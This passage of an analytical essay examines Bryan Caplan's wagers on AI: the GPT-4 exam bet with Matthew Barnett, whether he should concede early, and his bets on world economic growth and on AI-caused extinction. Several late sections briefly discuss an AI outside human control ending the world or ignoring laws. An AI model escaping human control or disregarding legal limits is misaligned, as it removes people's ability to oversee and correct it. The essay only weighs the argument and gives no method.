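| 90% | 53% | 35% | 89% | 11% |
| 95% | 74% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

Barnett can still be the underdog even if an AI is more likely than not to get an A on any given exam. He becomes the favourite only when its chance on each exam is above about 74 per cent.

Caplan's earlier and later expectations are at opposite ends of the table. He had expected an even mix of A's and B's by 2029, which gave him about an 11 per cent chance of losing. In March he gave himself a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning, which corresponds to an AI with an 88 to 91 per cent chance of an A on each exam. His 7 per cent chance on Manifold corresponds to about 92 per cent per exam.

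The exams are not really independent, but this matters much less for the later estimate than for the earlier one. If the AI got either all six A's or none, Barnett's chance of winning would be *p*. That would raise it from 11 to 50 per cent if *p* is 50 per cent, but only from 89 to 90 per cent if *p* is 90 per cent. Caplan expected a mix of grades, which rules out this extreme case, but some correlation would still have made his original position a little less safe than 11 per cent suggests.

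One A could not justify a figure as high as 90 per cent by itself. Someone who knows nothing about an AI's ability might think every number of A's from none to six equally likely. Two of those seven outcomes win the bet for Barnett, so his chance would be 2/7, or 29 per cent. If the AI then earns an A on another midterm of the same kind, Bayes' rule raises his chance to 46 per cent, and a second A raises it to 58 per cent. Reaching Caplan's figure also requires the general expectation in 2023 that Barnett would be able to choose a much better AI than GPT-4 by 2029.

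GPT-4 also did less well on the 2019 final exam from Aaronson's honours course on quantum information at the University of Texas at Austin. Aaronson believed the exam had never been on the public internet. GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100, equivalent to a B, while his students had averaged 74.4. He first announced a score of 73, but readers pointed out that a wrong answer had received full marks. Quantum information is far from labour economics, and the class average excluded struggling students who had already dropped the course. Still, the result shows that two A's from one professor did not guarantee an A on other exams, and the correction shows that marking can be off by several points.

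If the test had been held in April 2023 and had included both midterms GPT-4 had already taken, GPT-4 would have needed A's on three of the other four exams. With an 80 per cent chance of an A on each, it would have had an 82 per cent chance of doing so. Readers who told Caplan he had lost were therefore exaggerating, though the odds would have been strongly against him. By 2029, those two midterms will probably no longer be among the six exams.

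One of Caplan's readers thought Caplan had a better chance of winning than Caplan himself did. The reader would have paid up to 20 cents for a claim worth a dollar if Caplan won, and up to 30 cents if Caplan stopped asking what a named author had said.

The appeals clause works against Caplan. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed, he can ask Tabarrok to replace it with an earlier one. If the AI had a 90 per cent chance of an A on each exam, it would earn exactly four A's about 10 per cent of the time. If Tabarrok replaced one of the two missed exams in every such case, the AI would usually earn its fifth A on the replacement, and Caplan's chance of winning would fall from 11 per cent to under 3.

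### Barnett's own concession

Barnett faced the same choice that month and paid. He and Tamay Besiroglu had offered even odds that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would occur before 1 January 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives several of them. One was a score above 80 per cent on every task in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Another was a score above 90 per cent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, without a calculator. A third was a single training run that used either more than 10³⁰ calculations or hardware worth $1 billion.

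When Barnett conceded, he did not think he had lost yet. He called one person overconfident for saying that the MMLU and hardware milestones were essentially met. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4 per cent on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80 per cent in all 57 subjects. He also doubted that OpenAI would very soon spend more than $1 billion on training one model, though he did not think it implausible.

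He conceded anyway, with almost three years to go, because he thought it clear that he would very probably lose. If he did win, he expected it to be on a technicality, which he said would not be very interesting. He also preferred to settle the matter without delay. He did not ask Besiroglu to do the same, but Besiroglu paid as well. One of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research. That winner accepted the early payment but wanted to be able to reverse it if AI turned out to be slower after all.

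In the comments on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said he lost because he had overestimated how long AI would take and had not thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended past trends, he would have seen that he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot.

Like Caplan with the exam bet, Barnett thought in March 2023 that he would probably lose his own bet, and that a win would owe more to chance or wording than to good judgement. Unlike Caplan, he conceded before his bet was settled. When Barnett published GPT-4's A, he did not ask Caplan to concede too. He wrote that he was "still feeling good about the bet with nearly 6 years left on the clock".

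### Paying early or waiting

If Barnett wins, Caplan owes him $1,000. Conceding in March 2023 would have meant paying that sum at once. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, $1,000 paid in January 2029 was worth only about $795 in March 2023. Caplan also put his chance of winning at 10 to 15 per cent, which lowers the expected cost of waiting to between $675 and $715. His expected saving from not conceding was therefore roughly $300, about $205 of it from the delay and the rest from the chance of winning.

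Part of Caplan's gain from delay comes from inflation, which he mentioned when he declined to concede. If prices rise by 4 per cent a year, $1,000 in January 2029 will buy what $795 bought in March 2023. If they rise by 2 per cent, it will buy what $890 did. Lenders already charge for the inflation they expect, so this saving does not add to the interest. Inflation left Caplan better off than planned only if it exceeded what the terms already allowed for.

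Inflation is a good reason to pay a fixed debt late, but it has nothing to do with whether Caplan would win, since someone certain to lose would gain just as much from paying late. Relying on inflation is also awkward because the other side in his end-of-the-world bets must adjust its repayment to Caplan for inflation, while Barnett has no such protection.

The main arguments for conceding early are that it would have been fairer to Barnett, who has been without his money since January 2023, and that it would have avoided confusion about whether Caplan had lost. One of Caplan's readers told him that the mechanical chance of winning was not worth the time, and that he should pay and learn from it.

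But a bettor who expects to lose has no general duty to concede. The person who took the other side of Caplan's Ron Paul bet risked $1 to win $200, and no doubt expected to lose from the start. The bet was still worth making if he thought Paul had better than a 1 in 200 chance. If bettors had to concede as soon as they thought they would probably lose, nobody could bet on a long shot. Caplan's exam bet began at even odds, but his remaining chance of winning was likewise worth about $100.

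An opponent has conceded to Caplan early before, though in a much clearer case. Ben Haller had bet that Elizabeth Warren would win the presidency. Caplan reported at Econlib that Haller conceded in August 2020, three months before the election, because Warren had not even become the vice-presidential candidate. By then Haller had almost no chance of winning. A 10 to 15 per cent chance, by contrast, is only slightly worse than the chance of rolling a particular number on a die, and few people would expect a bettor to give that up.

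Caplan has also held opponents to the exact terms of a bet when that helped him. He won his European Union bet because Britain left a month after the deadline. He has little reason to complain if he loses the exam bet on its exact terms, but he is entitled to wait until those terms are met before conceding, even under his Bettor's Oath.

This defence gets weaker as his chance of winning shrinks. At Manifold's 7 per cent, that chance was worth $70 of the $1,000 before interest. If it fell to 1 per cent, he would be in Haller's position, waiting almost entirely for the sake of the delay.

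Holding the test early would settle the bet without anyone having to concede. The contract requires Caplan to give the exams by 30 January 2029 and does not forbid an earlier date, although it does not specify who may choose one. Barnett has a reason to wait, since he picks the AI and later ones should be better, but he earns nothing on his money in the meantime. At 4 per cent interest, $1,000 in January 2029 was worth about $920 in December 2026. If Barnett then thought an existing AI had better than a 92 per cent chance of five A's, he would have done better to ask for the test at once, even if he was certain to win in 2029. Caplan would face a weaker AI, but would have to pay two years sooner if he lost.

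## What Caplan changed his mind about

After GPT-4 earned two A's, Caplan reversed his view of what AI can do. He also came to expect larger economic effects, though he still thought they would take decades. He continued to believe that AI will not destroy humanity.

| Question | Before March 2023 | Spring 2023 | Latest statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can AI do? | Much less than its fans claim | GPT-4 is "the wolf" | AI has developed much faster than most people expected (2026) |
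| How much will it change the economy? | Very little | Perhaps ten times as much as he had thought, which could still be modest | Like electricity or the internet, it will take decades |
| Will it destroy humanity? | A "fanciful" worry (2017) | A "bizarre" argument | He scoffs at the idea (2026) |

### What AI can do

In January 2023 Caplan said ChatGPT amazed him "only a little", a line Barnett later quoted. He told The Guardian that the praise he heard had turned out to be exaggerated whenever he checked it, and that he assumed it still was.

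Caplan's post about GPT-4's first A is subtitled "When the answers change, I change my mind." In it he wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me" and that the software "truly is the exception that proves the rule". He now counted AI among the few technologies that live up to their promises, and kept his low opinion of the rest. The A also made him think it much more likely that the next version of DALL-E would be able to illustrate his third graphic novel. An economics exam doesn't test drawing, so he must have concluded that AI in general was advancing faster than he had assumed.

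Caplan's change of mind moved the odds on the exam bet from about 8 to 1 in his favour to about 7 to 1 against him.

On Twitter he wrote that AI enthusiasts had "cried wolf for decades". The post, as Aaronson reproduced it on 21 March 2023, continues, "GPT-4 is the wolf. I've seen it with my own eyes." Caplan meant that the enthusiasts had been wrong for years but were now right.

The second A removed Caplan's remaining doubts and led him to compare himself to the apostle Thomas. He quoted a passage from the Gospel of John that ends with Jesus telling Thomas to "be not faithless, but believing". The comparison is somewhat unflattering to Caplan, because Thomas's friends had been telling him the truth. Caplan's friends had overrated ChatGPT, but they were right that something unusual was happening.

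Caplan has not gone back on any of this. In July 2023 he wrote that Barnett "seems likely to beat me on our current AI bet". AI is not a constant theme of his blog, Bet On It. Only two of its nine posts from 8 to 29 April 2026 were about AI. One announced his bet with Colburn, and the other linked to an interview with Ariel Krakowski on education and AI.

### How much AI will change the economy

Caplan told The Guardian that GPT-4's rapid advance meant the economic effects would be "a lot bigger sooner than I expected". But he had expected very little, so the effects could be ten times as big as he had thought "and still not be huge". He was excited overall because he thought anything that increases production is good for living standards, even though some people lose, as funeral homes do from vaccines.

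He expected the effects to come slowly because he thinks even impressive technologies usually take much longer to matter economically than people expect. By his account, about 80 years passed between the first telephones and reliable calls to Europe, and electricity took several decades to spread. He also remembered years when the backspace key did not work in email, a problem he would have expected someone to fix in three minutes. He said it would be "almost unprecedented" for GPT to transform the economy within a few years.

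The telephone is a weak example, because businesses were using it within their own cities long before it could carry calls across the Atlantic, which was one of its hardest uses. Electricity is a better one, because factories had to rebuild around it before they gained much. It is less clear that AI faces a comparable delay. Anyone with a computer could use ChatGPT on the day of its release, although a company may still need years to reorganise its work around it.

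Robin Hanson, another George Mason economist, makes a similar argument in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on Overcoming Bias. The title is a pun on the economists' abbreviation for a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use. Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and says he gullibly swallowed the hype of that boom. He counts four cycles of boom and bust since 1900 in both share prices and enthusiasm for automation, with the latest bust still to come. He expects AI to take decades to have its big impact. Four cycles are not many to base a forecast on, and Hanson says he is not tracking the technical details this time. Caplan took the same approach in January 2023, and it led him to misjudge GPT-4.

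By 2026 even Cowen, whose enthusiastic emails had helped to prompt Caplan's first test, was forecasting modest growth. According to the summary of his talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects AI to raise growth only from about 2 per cent a year to about 2.5 because of "human bottlenecks". He still expects AI to change jobs and status radically, though without mass unemployment. An extra half a point a year would leave output about 10 per cent higher after 20 years than without it. That is far more than "very little", but it is the kind of gradual gain that Caplan predicts.

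Cowen's figure is a forecast, so it shows only that an economist who admired AI from the start came to agree with Caplan about its speed. Counting the firms that use AI would not settle whether Caplan is right either, because his claim is mainly about production, and a firm can adopt AI quickly without producing much more.

### Two bets on growth

Caplan has bet on this view twice. In July 2023 he bet Barnett that inflation-adjusted gross world product, the total output of all countries, will not exceed 130 per cent of its previous peak in any year by 1 January 2043. If it does, Caplan pays Barnett what $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought on 27 July 2023 are then worth. If not, Barnett pays him the value of $500 of the same shares. They used shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right.

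Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders for twice the stakes. Barnett also wins that bet if world energy consumption exceeds 130 per cent of its previous peak, so Caplan's version is slightly harder for Barnett to win.

Barnett argues that if AI can substitute for human labour, the number of AI workers can grow very fast, because companies can build computers quickly and copy software cheaply, while people take decades to raise and train. The AI workers would also improve the technology. He expects economic growth to speed up until it reaches physical limits, perhaps at a rate far above any seen so far.

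Caplan answered with the Kahneman maxim he had already used against the enthusiasm for ChatGPT. He listed bottlenecks in resources, distribution, technology and politics, and considered politics the worst. He asked how world output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to get building permits, and compared AI's prospects with those of nuclear power, which regulation has held back for decades. He argued that an AI could not talk its way past the regulators because there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be.

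But Barnett only needs output to grow by just over 30 per cent in one year, a rate at which it would take more than two and a half years to double. The limit on persuasion does not help Caplan either unless it is low, and he gave no reason to think it is.

A reader raised a better objection, that countries which resisted AI could be outcompeted. Suppose countries with a quarter of world output let AI expand freely and grow by 50 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 3 per cent. World growth is only about 15 per cent at first, but it passes 30 per cent in the fifth year because the fast countries' share of output keeps rising. The political bottlenecks would therefore have to hold almost everywhere to prevent this. However, no large economy has ever grown by 50 per cent a year, and the fast countries would need to find the materials and energy for it.

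The second bet is with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad, so the bet covers both outcomes. Karnofsky collects $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real world product is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan collects $1,000, with both sums adjusted for inflation.

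Caplan judges the result himself. He has promised to count production that official statistics leave out, such as goods that autonomous AIs make in outer space. The word "plausible" gives Karnofsky some protection, since Caplan must pay even if he is unsure that output has quadrupled. Unlike the contract for the exam bet, the terms also require payment and a public concession within three months of the result becoming unambiguous. If either man dies, nobody pays, but a substitute judge will still name a winner, with Tabarrok first on the list.

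Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 5,000) = 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

If both men are betting to make money, Karnofsky thinks the chance of a boom or a collapse on that scale is at least 17 per cent, and Caplan thinks it is at most 17 per cent. The odds do not show how far either man's estimate is from that figure, or how Karnofsky divides his probability between boom and collapse. The same calculation for Barnett gives 500 ÷ 2,500, or 20 per cent. In practice Barnett could accept a slightly lower probability, because the shares would probably be worth more after explosive growth than after an ordinary 20 years.

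The two bets test different things, as a few possible futures show.

| World product after 2024 | Bet with Barnett | Bet with Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.8% every year, reaching 1.7 times the 2024 level by 2044 | Caplan wins | Caplan wins |
| Grows 8% every year, reaching 4.7 times | Caplan wins | Karnofsky wins |
| Grows 31% in one year before 2043 and 2.8% in the others, reaching 2.2 times | Barnett wins | Caplan wins |
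| Falls by half, then recovers to its old level | Caplan wins | Karnofsky wins |

The 2.8 per cent is the average annual growth rate for the twentieth century, according to The Economist, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*. Fourfold growth in 20 years requires an average of about 7.2 per cent a year. If growth stayed at 2.8 per cent for the first ten years, it would have to average almost 12 per cent for the next ten.

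Karnofsky believes that his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. That record favours Caplan, but the longer history of growth gives Karnofsky some support. By The Economist's figures, growth averaged 0.1 per cent a year until 1700, 0.5 per cent from 1700 to 1820, and 1.9 per cent by the end of the nineteenth century. Anyone who had used the old average to forecast growth in 1700 would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Still, each of those increases took about a century, and Karnofsky needs a comparable one within 20 years to win.

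Caplan would not mind losing to Barnett, and he subtitled his post about the bet "I really hope I lose!" One reader thought it would be "incredibly funny" if the bet ended like the one on the European Union, with output at 3.99 times its 2024 level.

### The end of the world

Caplan, the optimist in both of his end-of-the-world bets, paid at the start, which gave the pessimist extra money to spend in whatever time was left.

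*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) sets out the terms. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky wins only if an AI outside human control ends the world, so Caplan would also win if someone deliberately used an obedient AI to do it. Yudkowsky insisted that Caplan's announcement mention that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's gift for winning bets.

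Caplan paid $100 and expects $200 in 2017 dollars after 13 years, a return of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. He could have doubled his money without betting if interest rates were that high, so he regarded the wager as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought such rates were highly unlikely, but vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

If *q* is the chance that AI ends the world before the deadline, *r* the interest rate above inflation that Caplan could earn elsewhere, and *T* the number of years, he gains on average if

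2(1 − *q*) > (1 + *r*)^*T*.

With *r* at 2 per cent and 13 years to wait, Caplan gains if *q* is below about 35 per cent. In April 2026 he paid Colburn $250 for $500 in under four years, a return of about 21 per cent a year above inflation. He gains from that bet if *q* is below about 46 per cent, assuming Colburn pays.

A pessimist who can borrow at 10 per cent would do better to take a bank loan than to accept Colburn's terms, since a bank could not collect after the end of the world either. Colburn may have found it hard to borrow, or he may have wanted to make a public point with a sum he could afford. The bet is therefore poor evidence of how likely he thinks the end of the world is.

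Caplan calls people who expect AI to destroy humanity "AI doomers". He added that he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years, which he thinks they would do if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain that the world will end by 2030. But someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent can be seriously worried and still expect a 90 per cent chance of having to repay the loan. And some pessimists would rather spend their time and money trying to prevent the disaster.

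GPT-4 did not change Caplan's mind about Yudkowsky's fear of AI, which he had found fanciful in 2017. In April 2023 he told The Guardian that the argument was bizarre. As he described it, an AI smart enough to increase its own intelligence would instantly become infinitely intelligent, and nobody could stop it. He objected that nothing else has ever been infinite. The people who believe this are very smart and articulate and "don't come off as crazy", he said, "but I just think that they are."

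A reader of the 2017 post asked Caplan whether the end of the world now looked more or less likely than in 2017. The closest he has come to answering is in the 2026 post about Colburn, where he scoffs at AI-driven extinction ("Bah!").

Caplan's objection to infinity does not refute the worry. Humans could lose control of an AI that was much more capable than they are, and Yudkowsky's terms in 2017 required only an AI outside human control. He would need to argue that AI will not become that capable, or that people would keep control of it if it did.

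### Whether the three views fit together

Caplan can consistently believe that AI passes his exams and that it will change the economy slowly, since electricity worked well long before it transformed factories. He used to compare AI with new technologies in general, most of which disappoint. Now that he considers AI an exception, he compares it with technologies that eventually succeeded, which are a natural guide to how fast it will change the economy. This makes his argument about growth better than his argument about exams. But it still rests on only a few examples, and AI had just improved faster than he expected from past technologies.

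Caplan's change of mind about AI's capability is harder to reconcile with his unchanged view of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2022 he gave AI a 1 per cent chance of becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity by 2030, and a 1 per cent chance of then wiping it out. If GPT-4 raised the first figure to 20 per cent, the combined chance would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. He could still laugh at the idea and would still be right to accept both end-of-the-world bets, but his estimate should have risen twentyfold. Leaving it unchanged would make sense only if he had never doubted that AI could become so powerful, and his remarks to The Guardian suggest that he had.

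His argument about bottlenecks does not fill this gap. Building permits slow down companies that obey the law, but an AI outside human control might ignore them. The bet with Karnofsky covers only catastrophes that people survive, because nobody would be left to pay after extinction. By accepting it, Caplan implied that the combined chance of output halving or rising fourfold is no more than one in six.

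Caplan changed his mind about AI's capabilities only after marking the exams himself, and he will be able to check world output directly in the 2040s. He cannot wait for such direct evidence about extinction, so he could change his mind about it only on weaker evidence than he required for GPT-4.
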